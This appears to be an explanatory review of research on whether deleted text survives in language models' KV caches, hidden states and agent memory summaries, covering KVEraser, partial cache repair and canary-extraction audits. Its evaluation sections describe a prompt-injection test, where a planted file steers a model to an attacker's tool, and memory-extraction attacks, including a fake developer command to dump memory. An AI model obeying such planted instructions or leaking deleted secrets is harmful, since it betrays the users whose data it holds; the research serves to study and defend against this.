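- **Suffix recomputed:** the software replaces the status and recomputes everything after it.
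- **Clean:** the model processed the whole prompt with the new status.

Let $m$ be the model's score for refusing minus its score for cancelling. Decision recovery is then

$$\frac{m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{stale}}},$$

which is 0 if the model behaves as though the order were still pending and 1 if it behaves as it does with the clean cache.

Replacing only the field gave a recovery of −0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.005 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.137 on Mistral-7B. Recomputing everything after the field gave 1.0. The old decision therefore came almost entirely from the cache entries of later tokens.

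Li copied entries from a cache with the opposite conclusion, a few positions at a time, to find out which tokens mattered. On two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, the eight later tokens with the largest individual effects accounted for 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random later tokens.

The contrast was weaker on Gemma and Mistral, which Li tested on a different task with 18 prompts each. There, eight random tokens accounted for about half the decision (0.48 and 0.53), compared with about 0.95 for the chosen eight. An operator who cleared a few tokens to remove the old conclusion from those models would probably leave other copies behind.

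Li also planted a false conclusion by leaving the status field correct but taking the later tokens' cache entries from a prompt with the opposite answer. The model's answer matched those entries rather than the status field, with a recovery of 0.98 to 1.02 on the first three models.

### A conclusion rather than a copy

Li tested whether the later tokens hold only a copy of the status, which the model reads when it decides. The test used a similar prompt about a customer's account role, with one word of the policy changed so that it restricted the customer in only one of two versions. Copying the later tokens' entries between versions reproduced 0.998 to 1.009 of the change in the decision, while copying the changed word's own entries reproduced between −0.007 and 0.007. A copy of the role can't explain this, because the role was the same in both versions.

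A further test makes it unlikely that the later tokens merely held a copy of the changed word from the policy. Li combined two roles with two versions of the policy, so that the right action depended on both. Using a linear probe, Li could still read the right action from the later tokens about a third of the way through the model's layers. The answer at the token that produces the decision became settled only about twelve layers later. The model had apparently combined the role with the policy and stored the result before it had to act.

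The effect is much weaker for questions that only ask for a value stated in the prompt, where replacing the field alone recovered 0.25 to 0.63 of the answer. Asking for Alice's door code is one such question, so removing the entries for the digits should matter more than it did for the order. Whether a courier can get in on Friday is closer to the order case, because the model may have stored the answer separately from the code. Cai and Cai's results fit this distinction, since their models could often repeat a simple state from the remaining entries but never a three-digit number.

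### Written reasoning and appended corrections

Replacing only the field works if the model reasons in writing before it decides. On Qwen3-8B, the same edit recovered none of the decision without reasoning and all of it with reasoning. While reasoning, the model rereads the field and works out a new conclusion. This takes extra computation. In one recorded example, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning after the edit, compared with 249 when it started from a clean cache. The edit also works more completely on some models than on others.

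A more dependable fix is to leave the cache unchanged and append a correction, such as a note that the account role has changed and the new value overrides the old one. On eight tasks with Qwen3-8B, this always produced the right decision without any reasoning, and the model processed only about 12% as many tokens as for the whole prompt. Simply restating the new value worked about as well. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate worked less well, with a probability of 0.81 for the safe action.

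The correction still worked in long sessions. When Li changed a field back and forth over 28 turns and appended a correction each time, the model's scores stayed close to those from a fully recomputed cache, and the gap did not widen as the session grew.

Both fixes rely on a new value that the model can use instead of the old one. If Alice changes her code and tells the assistant, it will probably use the new code, although the old one remains in the text and the cache. If she only wants the old code deleted, the appended line can only be an instruction to ignore it.

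Li and colleagues tested such a request in their KVEraser study. The context gave two "magic numbers" for the same key, and the instruction told the model to ignore the first. Llama-3.1-8B gave only the remaining number in 5% of cases when the context was about 1,000 tokens long and in 51% when it was 32,000. Qwen3-8B increasingly gave both numbers as the context grew. The instruction also quoted the sentence to be ignored, so in Alice's case it would have put the code back into the context.

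### How KVEraser offsets the suffix

KVEraser, which Li and colleagues developed at Georgia Tech and Meta, is meant for deletions without a replacement value. It keeps the contaminated suffix and puts new entries in the place of the deleted span to counteract it. For a context $x = p \oplus e \oplus s$, with prefix $p$, deleted span $e$ and suffix $s$, the edited cache is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KV}} = \mathrm{KV}_p(x) \oplus \mathrm{KV}^{\text{steer}} \oplus \mathrm{KV}_s(x).$$

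The first and last parts are unchanged. The middle part consists of steering entries and has the same number of positions as the deleted span, so the later tokens don't have to move.

When the model answers a question, it attends to the steering entries together with the suffix. Ideally, the steering entries would add what the stale suffix lacks and cancel what it should no longer contribute. In one attention layer that would mean

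$$\sum_{j \in e} \hat{w}_j \hat{v}_j \approx \sum_{j \in s} \left(\tilde{w}_j \tilde{v}_j - w_j v_j\right),$$

where $\tilde{w}_j$ and $\tilde{v}_j$ are the attention weights and values from a clean cache, $w_j$ and $v_j$ are those from the contaminated one, and $\hat{w}_j$ and $\hat{v}_j$ belong to the steering entries. Li and colleagues offer this only as intuition, and their training does not enforce it.

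A second network, the eraser, produces the steering entries. It is the same language model with a small trainable addition, about 0.6% as large as the model itself. It reads the prefix's cache and the deleted span, but neither the suffix nor the user's later question. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give the model the context without the deleted span, ask a question $u$, and record the answer $a$.
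2. Give it the full context, and let the eraser replace the span's entries.
3. Ask the same question, and adjust the eraser to make the recorded answer more likely.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\!\left(a_t \mid \widehat{\mathrm{KV}}_\phi, u, a_{<t}\right),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the eraser's trainable numbers and $\theta$ for the model's fixed weights. Li and colleagues first trained the eraser on 80,000 examples, each a long Wikipedia document into which they had inserted a 100-token Wikipedia passage on a similar subject. They then trained it on about 11,500 examples closer to the final tasks.

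KVEraser does less work because it computes entries for $e$ instead of $s$. Computing $L$ new entries after the prefix $p$ requires $L|p| + L(L+1)/2$ comparisons between tokens in each layer and attention head. In the earlier example, Alice's 12-token message has 400 tokens before it and 588 after it. KVEraser would make 4,878 comparisons and full recomputation 408,366, about 84 times as many. The total time differs by less because both methods still have to generate the answer. As the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, KVEraser's total time on Qwen3-8B rose by 30%, while full recomputation's rose to 17.6 times its starting value.

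### Accuracy after erasing

Li and colleagues tested KVEraser on three tasks. In the controlled task, the model had to give only the second of the two magic numbers. In the document task, the deleted span was a misleading passage, and the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without it. In the tool task, the deleted span was a file with malicious instructions to choose a particular wrong tool. The eraser had not been trained on the datasets in the document and tool tasks.

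The table gives the share of correct answers. The figures for the controlled task are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the others are for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Controlled, 1,000 tokens | Controlled, 32,000 tokens | 822 document questions | 100 tool choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KVEraser | 100% | 100% | 89% | 86% |
| Recomputing the first 15% of the suffix | 22% | 29% | 80% | 42% |
| Recomputing the last 15% of the suffix | 26% | 27% | 60% | 55% |
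| Dropping the span's entries and closing the gap | 0% | 3% | 60% | 28% |
| Instruction to ignore the span | 5% | 51% | 24% | 62% |

Full recomputation also scored 100% on the controlled task and did better than KVEraser on the other two. It took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long on the document questions and 10.7 times as long on the tool choices.

KVEraser's errors suggest that the deleted text still had some influence. In 46 of its 94 wrong answers to the document questions, the model relied on the deleted passage. In all 14 failures on the tool task, it chose the attacker's tool. The attack had succeeded in every test case before erasure, so reducing its success rate to 14% is a large improvement, but an operator removing planted instructions would probably want a much lower rate.

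In a separate test with an earlier version of the eraser, accuracy also fell as spans got longer, from 85% for 20 tokens to 78% for 1,000. All of the tests deleted a single continuous span at a known position. Alice's code might appear in her message, the assistant's reply and a tool call, but nobody has tested erasing separate spans one after another.

### Why the same answers don't mean the same cache

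Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reused suffix still reflects the deleted span. They aim to reproduce how the model behaves with a clean cache, not the clean cache itself. In their definition, answers that are likely under the clean cache should have about the same probabilities under the edited one.

An assistant can meet this standard and still leak the deleted information. Suppose that after the deletion it says "I don't know your door code" 99.9% of the time, just as a copy that never saw the code does. It could still rank the deleted code, 74200, first among the 100,000 possible codes, as long as every code remained unlikely. A test of the assistant's usual answers would miss this, but an exposure test like those used for canaries would detect it.

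The offset may also fail for unusual questions. The question affects how much attention the suffix and the steering entries each receive, but the eraser has to set the steering entries before the question is asked. Li and colleagues trained and tested the eraser with ordinary questions and did not report any attempts to extract the deleted text.

The steering entries could reveal the message, because the eraser computes them from it. In the model's first layer, the value vector at each position depends only on the token there. For Qwen3-8B this vector has 1,024 numbers, and the eraser's small addition can alter the calculation in at most 16 dimensions, so different tokens should still produce clearly different vectors. Someone with the cache, the model and the eraser could compute the vector for every token in the vocabulary and look up Alice's message one token at a time. This follows from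 the design, but Li and colleagues did not report testing it. If this is right, the message would be easier to recover from a cache edited by KVEraser than from one where the software had dropped the message's entries.

### Traces in an unchanged suffix

No published study seems to have probed the suffix of a KVEraser cache. However, KVEraser doesn't alter the suffix, so it is identical to the one that remains when software only drops the span. Experiments on that simpler case therefore apply directly to KVEraser. In one of them, Kontonis and colleagues used a probe to recover about two thirds of a passcode's digits from later cache entries.

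DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether models can use such traces without special training. They kept only the 512 most recent tokens in the cache, so a secret code near the start of the text eventually dropped out. They then compared the model's scores for four possible codes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. None of the codes appeared in the question.

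When the code was missing from the cache only while the model processed the final token, accuracy ranged from 32% for the smallest model to 100% for the largest, Meta's Muse Glimmer. This result is weak evidence about Alice's case, because the model processed nearly all of the question while the code was still in the cache and could have looked it up then.

A test with a larger gap comes closer. By the time the code had been gone for about nine tokens, the model had processed almost the whole question without it, so most of the information must have come from the entries of the unrelated text in between. Muse Glimmer still chose the correct code from four options 96% of the time, Mistral-7B 89% and Llama-3.1-8B 56%, while two small Qwen models were close to guessing. Choosing among four codes is much easier than reciting a five-digit one. Mistral and Muse Glimmer use this kind of moving window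 in their architectures, and DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training with it may teach a model to pass information forward.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, directly measured how much a kept suffix contributes. They used 600 short histories in which some facts change. In one example, Mike Mignola first appears as the creator of the character Abe Sapien and an employee of Dark Horse Comics. A later update changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The researchers hid the old creator record and asked who had employed the original creator.

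They compared three ways of handling the old record. The first hides it and keeps the later entries. The second also removes the record's entries from the cache and moves the later ones up, without recomputing them. The third hides the record and recomputes the later entries in their original positions. The table gives the share of questions about the past that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Record hidden | Entries removed, later ones moved up | Later entries recomputed |
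|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 74% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 81% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 82% | 45% |

Removing the record's own cache entries made almost no difference, while recomputing the later entries caused a drop of 20 to 41 percentage points. Since the remaining text was the same, the drop measures how much the models gained from traces of the hidden record.

In 520 of the 600 cases, the answer still appeared in the remaining text, and these cases accounted for nearly all of the loss. The kept entries therefore mostly connected the question to the answer. Similarly, if 74200 also appears in a list of door codes elsewhere in the conversation, the suffix may still reveal which one is Alice's.

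The same traces also lowered accuracy on questions about the present state. Qwen3-32B answered 96% of these questions correctly when the cache entries were recomputed, but 84% when the old record was only hidden.

Recomputation can also remove information that somebody still needs. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, a first record gave a duration as 12 hours, and a second changed it to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. On 60 such updates, Qwen3-32B gave the full answer in 60% of cases when the researchers hid the first record and in only 5% when they deleted it and recomputed. Hiding just the old number preserved all 60 answers. An operator who wants to remove a secret without breaking later references should therefore delete only the secret, provided the rest of the message doesn't reveal it.

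### Recomputing a small part of the suffix

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, looked for a compromise between keeping the whole suffix and recomputing all of it. Their method drops the deleted span, moves the later entries up, and then recomputes a few passages related to the next question:

1. Divide the suffix into sentences, paragraphs or similar units.
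2. Compare the words in each unit with those in the question, using the model's own table of word vectors.
3. Recompute the best-matching units until they reach a set share of the suffix, such as 2%.

On the magic-number task, recomputing 2% of the suffix gave correct answers in 90% to 100% of 96 cases, depending on the model. With no recomputation, the largest of the five models was right 69% of the time, and the other four were right at most 14% of the time.

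The choice of tokens mattered more than their number. On Qwen3-8B, with the same 2% budget, recomputing random units gave 2% correct answers, recomputing the individual tokens that best matched the question gave 7%, and recomputing selected whole units gave 90%. This may explain why Li and colleagues got poor results from recomputing a fixed 15% of the suffix.

In this task, the units that match the question are likely to include the sentence with the surviving number. Recomputing that sentence helps the model find the right answer, but it doesn't remove information about the deleted number from other tokens.

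In a test using ordinary questions about documents, Yu and colleagues inserted an irrelevant passage and then deleted it. Llama-3.3-70B answered 54.7% of 1,200 test cases correctly with the cached suffix left unchanged, 56.9% after recomputing 5% of it, and 57.0% after processing the whole text again. Leaving the suffix unchanged lowered accuracy by only about two points, so nearly matching full reprocessing at 5% is weak evidence that the passage's traces are gone. Recomputing 5% also saved little time on these short texts, taking 0.54 seconds per question compared with 0.64 for the whole suffix.

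For Alice's conversation, a 5% budget would cover 30 of the 588 later tokens and leave 558 as they were. Even the 30 new entries would not be completely clean, because the model computes them while attending to earlier tokens that it has not refreshed. If the attention weights stay the same, Yu and colleagues show that the error in a refreshed token's attention output is at most

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} \lVert v_j - v_j^{\star} \rVert,$$

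where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, $v_j$ is the value now in the cache and $v_j^{\star}$ is the value after full recomputation. A refreshed token can therefore pick up traces again from any stale token that it attends to.

The selection also depends on the next question. The method would refresh different passages for a question about Friday's courier than for one about Alice's dentist, and in neither case is it designed to find the tokens with the most information about the code. Yu and colleagues warn that a repaired cache may retain deleted information, and that accurate answers don't show that confidential data is gone.

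### Exact erasure

A stricter standard considers what the cache could depend on, whatever the model says. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) allows a system to keep a stored state only if, given everything that remains, the state is independent of the deleted content. Writing $G$ for the deleted content, $R$ for the remaining inputs and $C$ for the cache, this means

$$\Pr(C \mid R, G) = \Pr(C \mid R).$$

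After a complete deletion, someone who already has the remaining text would learn nothing more about the deleted message from the cache. In a standard transformer, recomputing every entry after the deleted span meets this condition. KVEraser and partial repair don't meet it, because both keep entries that the model computed while the message was in context.

Full recomputation takes less computation if fewer cache entries depend on the deleted text. *Memory as a cache* (2026) describes a design in which deleting a block of text from memory leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded the block. In all 40 combinations tested with planted facts, deleting the relevant block reduced retrieval to the rate for facts that had never been in memory. Deleting a neighbouring block changed the retrieval rate by less than four percentage points.

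Li's study includes a related arrangement for an agent's notes about a user. The software computes cache entries for each block of notes separately, then joins them and places them just before the user's question. No block depends on another, so removing one leaves no trace of it in the others, and only the question and whatever follows it need recomputing. Dividing the notes into as many as 16 blocks did not change Qwen3-4B's decisions when the facts were independent.

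Separate blocks work less well when one note refers to another. One of Alice's notes might say that the garage uses the same code as the front door, while another gives the front-door code. When the entries are computed separately, the model can't connect the two notes until somebody asks. In 80 test cases of this kind with Llama-3.1-8B, decisions matched those from full recomputation 76% of the time when the linked notes were in the same block and 46% when they were in different blocks.

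## How much an earlier plan still affects an agent's hidden states

Most cache experiments looked for traces soon after the text was deleted, often within a few hundred tokens. A working agent may continue for dozens of steps after Alice deletes her message. If traces weakened quickly during those steps, an operator who couldn't run a full recomputation could wait for them to fade.

The strongest evidence that earlier context quickly loses its effect comes from a study of plans rather than secrets. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how much an agent's plan changes its hidden states and found that the effect fell by about three quarters between the agent's first and second actions. They chose plans because agents write them early and are supposed to use them later. The claims in the paper's October version are more cautious than those in its June abstract.

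### Replay pairing

The experiments took place in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks. The agent might have to heat some food and put it on a table. It types commands such as "go to fridge 1" and reads a description of what it finds. Mehta and Datta call their method replay pairing:

1. Let the agent state a plan and carry out the task, and record each action and the observation that followed.
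2. Run the model over this record with the plan exchange in the history (run A). Just before each action, save the hidden state of the last token at several layers.
3. Remove the plan exchange, run the model over the rest of the record, and save the same states (run B).

The contrast at action $k$ is the average cosine distance between the two runs over 15 sampled layers:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{\ell}\left(1 - \frac{a_{\ell k}^{\top} b_{\ell k}}{\lVert a_{\ell k}\rVert\,\lVert b_{\ell k}\rVert}\right),$$

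where $a_{\ell k}$ and $b_{\ell k}$ are the states at layer $\ell$ in runs A and B. It is 0 if the states always point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

On 80 tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the contrast was 0.453 at the first action, 0.110 at the second, 0.060 at the third and 0.027 at the fifth. It fell by a factor of 4.1 from the first action to the second, and by a factor of 5.6 with Llama-3.1-8B. These ratios are probably more reliable than the absolute values. On a subset of five tasks that Mehta and Datta used to compare models, the 70B model's contrast at the first action was at most 0.184 at any layer they listed.

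A linear model could also predict the contrast from the hidden state at layer 32. On held-out tasks, it explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for a baseline using only the number of actions that had passed. The state therefore contains some information, beyond the step number, about how strongly the plan exchange is affecting it, but this does not show that the state contains the plan itself.

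### Neither run deletes anything

The model has the plan in its context throughout run A and never reads it in run B. Comparing the runs therefore measures how much a plan that is still in context affects the model just before an action. An agent whose plan had been deleted would match neither run, because it would have read the plan and lost it but kept the cache entries computed between the reading and the deletion. Mehta and Datta say that their method measures sensitivity to keeping an exchange, "not isolated plan content or later eviction".

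Run B's history also accumulates information about the plan, because it contains the actions of an agent that was following it. Once that agent has taken an apple to the microwave, for example, the model can predict much of the rest of the plan. The contrast can therefore shrink even if run A has lost no information about the plan.

Written reasoning makes this worse, because a model often restates its plan while it thinks. Mehta and Datta tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which reasons in writing before it acts. When they removed the earlier reasoning from run B, the contrast at the first action rose from 0.022 to 0.058 on five tasks. Run A kept its reasoning, so some of that rise may have come from making the two histories less alike. In the October version, they call for treating both runs the same way.

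The histories differ in other ways too. Run A's is longer, so the same action comes later in it. Just before the first action, the most recent text in run A is a plan, and in run B it isn't. Before the second, the most recent text in both is the same action and observation. The contrast would therefore probably drop at the second action even if the plan mattered just as much as before. The contrast fell in nearly the same way for all six types of task, whatever the length of the plan. A measure of the plan's content might be expected to fall more slowly for longer plans, because they have more left to carry out at the second action.

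Other studies have used the controls missing here. Zhou and colleagues controlled for position in their tests with changing facts, and found that recomputing the later cache entries in place affected answers about the past far more than moving them did. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled for length in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* by replacing a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original reply's length. Across 264 conversations, the short version raised task scores by 0.069 on a 0-to-1 scale and the length-matched version by 0.068. Both comparisons scored answers rather than hidden states, though, and cosine distance may be more sensitive to position and length than answers are.

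### A door code at a distance of 0.00025

Even without these confounds, a small cosine distance wouldn't show that a particular detail had gone. Suppose a hidden state has eleven numbers. One is always 100, whatever the model has read. The other ten stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the model sets the one for the first digit of Alice's code to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. An agent that read 74200 and one that never read a code would then have the states

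$$a = (100,\ 0,0,0,0,0,0,0,1,0,0), \qquad b = (100,\ 0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0).$$

The cosine distance between them is

$$1 - \frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.00005.$$

A probe that picks the largest of the last ten numbers would get the digit right every time. With 50 such numbers instead of ten, the state could hold all five digits at a distance of about 0.00025, roughly a hundredth of the contrast that Mehta and Datta found at the fifth action.

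The distance can also be this large when the states contain no information about the plan. Suppose each state has one more number, which is 50 in run A and 0 in run B only because run A's history is longer. The distance would then be about 0.11, close to the real contrast at the second action.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four older language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and found that one to five of the 768 dimensions often dominated cosine similarity in the later layers. In two layers of one model, a single dimension accounted for about 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. The dominant dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, but were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions. Rescaling every dimension to the same mean and spread largely corrected the problem, and would be an easy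 check to add to replay pairing.

To find out whether Alice's code is still readable, a researcher has to try to decode it from the hidden states. A more elaborate measure of similarity would not be enough. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) showed that two popular measures, CKA and CCA, reflect average agreement across many possible decoding tasks. Two sets of hidden states can agree on nearly all of those tasks and still differ on the one that matters to Alice.

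### The opposite trend in Qwen3

In Qwen3-32B with written reasoning switched on, the contrast rose from 0.030 at the second action to about 0.13 by the nineteenth, across 15 tasks. This doesn't show that the plan became more important, because the same confounds apply and small differences between the two histories may have accumulated. But it does show that the contrast doesn't always fade after an action or two.

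The kind of text probably matters too. *MemDecay* (2026) reports that in two small Qwen models, attention to an agent's system instructions took 148 to 189 generated tokens to fall by half, while attention to its scratchpad reasoning took 14 to 16. All of this text was still in the context, so these figures don't describe traces of deleted text either. But the difference suggests that a result about plans may not carry over to a standing instruction or a door code.

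### Task success after eviction

Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when an agent actually loses its history. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 ALFWorld tasks five times under each of four policies, with at most 20 steps per attempt. Under the fourth policy, the software put the plan back whenever a probe indicated that its effect had weakened, which happened about six times per run.

| What stayed in the prompt, besides the system instructions | Successful runs out of 150 | Success rate |
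|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| Last four messages | 33 | 22.0% |
| Last four messages and the plan | 31 | 20.7% |
| Last four messages, with the plan put back at times | 37 | 24.7% |

Five attempts at the same task are not independent, and the task-level records needed to correct for this are missing, so the October version presents the test as descriptive. The loss from eviction is large even allowing for this dependence. If all five attempts at a task always succeeded or failed together, leaving only 30 independent results per policy, the 34.7-point gap would still be nearly three standard errors. The comparison between keeping and dropping the plan is much less certain. Under the same pessimistic assumption, the data would be compatible with a true benefit of almost 20 points from keeping the plan. If all 150 runs were independent, the largest compatible benefit would be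 about 8 points.

The most likely reason the plan didn't help is that the agent had also lost track of what it had done. *RLiD* (2026) describes this failure in a small model trained on ALFWorld with only two steps of history. In the failed runs that the researchers inspected, the model mostly revisited the same three or four places and left other cupboards unopened. Adding a list of visited and unvisited places raised success from 91.8% to 97.8% in a matched comparison. The 91.8% success rate without the list also shows that a short history lowers success much less when an agent has trained with one.

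Cutting an agent's context also hurt its performance in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), where each doubling of a task's length reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the natural context and about 50% with a compressed one. Reminders of the plan can help in other settings, however. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a programming agent and observed that periodic reminders could improve its success, although a poor plan did more harm than having none.

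These results show that agents need much of the text in their history, which is another reason to delete only what must be removed. They don't show whether a deleted plan leaves a trace. The contrast was also a poor guide to behaviour. When Mehta and Datta shifted the hidden states in the direction associated with having the plan, success went from 54.7% to 56.0%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

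### Measuring the decay of a removed item

Cached keys and values don't change with time. If software drops Alice's message and keeps the cached suffix, the entries for the assistant's reply will be the same 50 steps later, including any information they contain about her code. A thief who copies the cache at that point gets all of those entries. But the model could draw on them less over time, and less information about the code could reach the entries it computes later. If an agent's software sends the whole edited conversation for reprocessing at each step, the old entries are not used.

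DeLise and Cromelin came closest to measuring this directly, using their cache of the 512 most recent tokens. In one experiment, an instruction defined the secret as whatever followed a certain marker, and the marker and code appeared later in the text. When the question came, the code had left the cache 32 to 256 tokens earlier. When fewer than 512 tokens of filler separated the instruction from the marker, Muse Glimmer still picked the right code from four options 95% of the time on average, and Mistral-7B did so 54% of the time. With a longer separation, these figures fell to 63% and 40%, and the other three models were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

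The trace weakened at very different rates in different models, and in the best one it lasted well after the code was no longer in context. But even at the greatest distance tested, the model had processed about half of the remaining tokens while the code was still in context. The experiment doesn't show what happens to the trace once those tokens are gone too.

Measuring the decay directly requires an agent that reads the item and then loses it. For a door code, such an experiment could use three copies of the same agent:

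- **Kept:** the agent reads a message with a random code, and the message stays in the cache.
- **Removed:** the agent reads the same message and replies. The software then drops the message's entries and keeps everything after them in its original position.
- **Never exposed:** the agent reads a neutral message of the same length, and the software drops it at the same point.

All three would then process the same reply and the same long series of actions and observations, recorded from an agent that never saw the code. Using the same recording keeps the code out of the later text and makes the histories equal in length. After $k$ steps, the researcher would copy each cache, ask for the code using the copy, and record the probability $p_k$ that the model assigns to the correct code. Using a copy keeps the question from affecting later measurements.

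*Random Attention* (2026) supplies a suitable scale, which it uses to measure how much of a planted fact survives when some parts of the cache lose it. Applied here, it would be

$$R_k = \frac{\log p_k^{\text{removed}} - \log p_k^{\text{never}}}{\log p_k^{\text{kept}} - \log p_k^{\text{never}}}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that removal made no difference to the model's answer, and a value of 0 would mean that the agent did no better than one that had never read the code. Plotting $R_k$ over 50 steps, for example, would show how fast the usable trace decays. The researcher would have to repeat this with many codes and several models, because the results for Llama and Qwen3 differed so much.

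Each measurement would also need a probe trained on other codes and applied only to the entries computed during step $k$. If $R_k$ fell to zero while the probe could still decode digits of the code, the agent would have stopped using the code but would still be copying it into new entries. If an operator then cleared the old suffix to save memory, the code would remain in those newer entries.

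## Deleted secrets that survive in summaries

Cached states usually expire within a day, but a summary in an agent's long-term memory can last for years. The agent reads the summary as ordinary text, so asking for a deleted secret may be enough to recover it. In two 2026 audits, researchers planted a secret, built up the agent's memory, deleted the original record and asked for the secret. They recovered it in about 20% of cases in one audit and about two thirds in the other.

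### What a summary leaves out

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* planted three canaries in each of 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark of multi-session conversations. The canaries appeared in sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". About 5.6 billion strings fit the token's pattern.

The agent's memory held the user's messages word for word, the key personal facts from each session, or a one-sentence summary of each session. For every question, the agent retrieved one, three or six pieces of this memory. The attacker could only ask questions. One asked for the token directly, another asked what the agent remembered about the user, and a third imitated a developer's command to dump the memory. The researchers counted the canaries that the agent repeated exactly, and checked separately whether it could still answer ordinary questions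 about the user.

| Form of memory | Gemma 3 12B: canaries extracted | Gemma 3 12B: questions answered | GPT-4o-mini: canaries extracted | GPT-4o-mini: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 73% | 57% | 70% | 59% |
| Key facts | 29% | 52% | 28% | 54% |
| One sentence | 27% | 50% | 2% | 52% |

Reducing the messages to key facts cut extraction by about 60% on both models, at a cost of five percentage points in correct answers. Extraction fell by a similar proportion with Llama-3.1-8B, and with Gemma on the LoCoMo dialogues. (The abstract in the ICML conference's listing of *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* still gives older figures of 76% and 64%.)

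With word-for-word memory, retrieving more text helped both the user and the attacker. When Gemma retrieved six pieces instead of one, its correct answers rose from 46% to 66% and the extraction rate rose from 47% to about 90%. With summaries, the number of pieces made almost no difference to extraction. If a session's summary leaves out the token, retrieving other sessions' summaries won't recover it.

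GPT-4o-mini often gave a token when asked directly, but it never did in response to the fake developer command, even when the full messages were in its memory. A test that used only that command would have found no leak.

Summarising does not reliably protect other kinds of information. Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, tested six models on medical, legal and other documents, and found that the models' summaries frequently leaked personal details. Summaries that people wrote with privacy in mind leaked much less. A summary for an agent's memory is supposed to keep facts about the user, so it is probably more likely to keep a diagnosis than a random token.

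### Five ways to delete

The same researchers then deleted the canaries in several ways and repeated their questions. Their measure, the Forgetting Residue Score (FRS), is the extraction rate after deletion, calculated separately for the original messages and the summaries:

$$M'_S = \mathrm{forget}(M_S, c, \text{mode}), \qquad \mathrm{FRS}_t(S, \text{mode}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{AER}_t(M'_S, c)\right].$$

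Here $M_S$ is the memory at summarising level $S$, $c$ is the canary, and $M'_S$ is the memory after deletion. $\mathrm{AER}_t$ is the share of canaries that the attacker extracts from tier $t$, either the original messages or the summaries. The table gives the higher of the two scores for Gemma.

| Deletion mode | What the software does | Word for word | Key facts | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
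| None | Leaves everything as it was | 79% | 21% | 19% |
| Source only | Removes the secret from the original text but keeps the old embedding and summary | 0% | 21% | 19% |
| Source and new summary | Removes the secret from the source, recomputes its embedding and summarises the cleaned text again | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full purge | Removes the secret from sources and summaries, recomputes their embeddings and drops any piece left empty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
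| Tombstone | Replaces the secret with the word REDACTED everywhere and recomputes the embeddings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the agent relied on summaries, deleting the source did nothing to stop the leak. GPT-4o-mini gave the same result, with 20% of canaries recoverable from key facts before the source was deleted and 22% after. The 20% figure therefore depends on how often the summaries kept the token. With word-for-word memory, removing the token from the text was enough to stop the agent from repeating it, even though the old embedding remained, because the model can't read embeddings.

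The deletion test used only 50 histories per model, so these rates are imprecise. The 95% interval around GPT-4o-mini's 22% runs from 14% to 31%. The zeros are also uncertain, because a true rate of 6% would still produce a zero in about one of every 20 tests of 50 independent histories. However, the last three modes leave no copy of the token in any text the agent can retrieve, and no model could guess it, so the rate should be zero if deletion works correctly.

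The researchers included the tombstone mode partly to see whether a model would fill in the gap from the surrounding text. When the missing text is a random token, the surrounding text offers no clues. But if a note said that Alice carries an adrenaline injector because she is allergic to REDACTED, a model might well guess peanuts.

### Comparison with agents that never read the secret

For the other audit, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave every agent a never-exposed twin. They invented 200 users, each with a secret code and some background facts, and ran two versions of each user's agent:

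1. In the exposed version, one record in the agent's memory contains the code. In the never-exposed version, a neutral record takes its place.
2. The software joins all the records into a summary.
3. It deletes the record with the code, or the neutral one, and leaves the summary alone.
4. The model reads everything left in memory and answers one direct question, such as "What is my access code?"

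Let $R_i$ be 1 if the answer for user $i$ matches the code exactly and 0 otherwise. The estimate of how much recovery comes from having read the code is

$$\Delta\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i^{\text{exposed}} - R_i^{\text{never}}\right).$$

Qwen2.5-7B gave the right code for 136 of the 200 exposed agents and none of the 200 twins, a difference of 68 percentage points (95% interval 61.5 to 74.5). On another 200 users, built from different templates and vocabulary, it gave the right code for 128 (64%) and again for none of the twins. When the memory held only individual records and no summary, deleting the record reduced recovery to zero, so the recovered codes came from the summary.

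The average combines very different results. In the first set, the model recovered 48 of 50 codes stated in a single record, 38 of 50 restated in several records, and all 50 that came with related clues. It recovered none of the 50 codes split across separate records.

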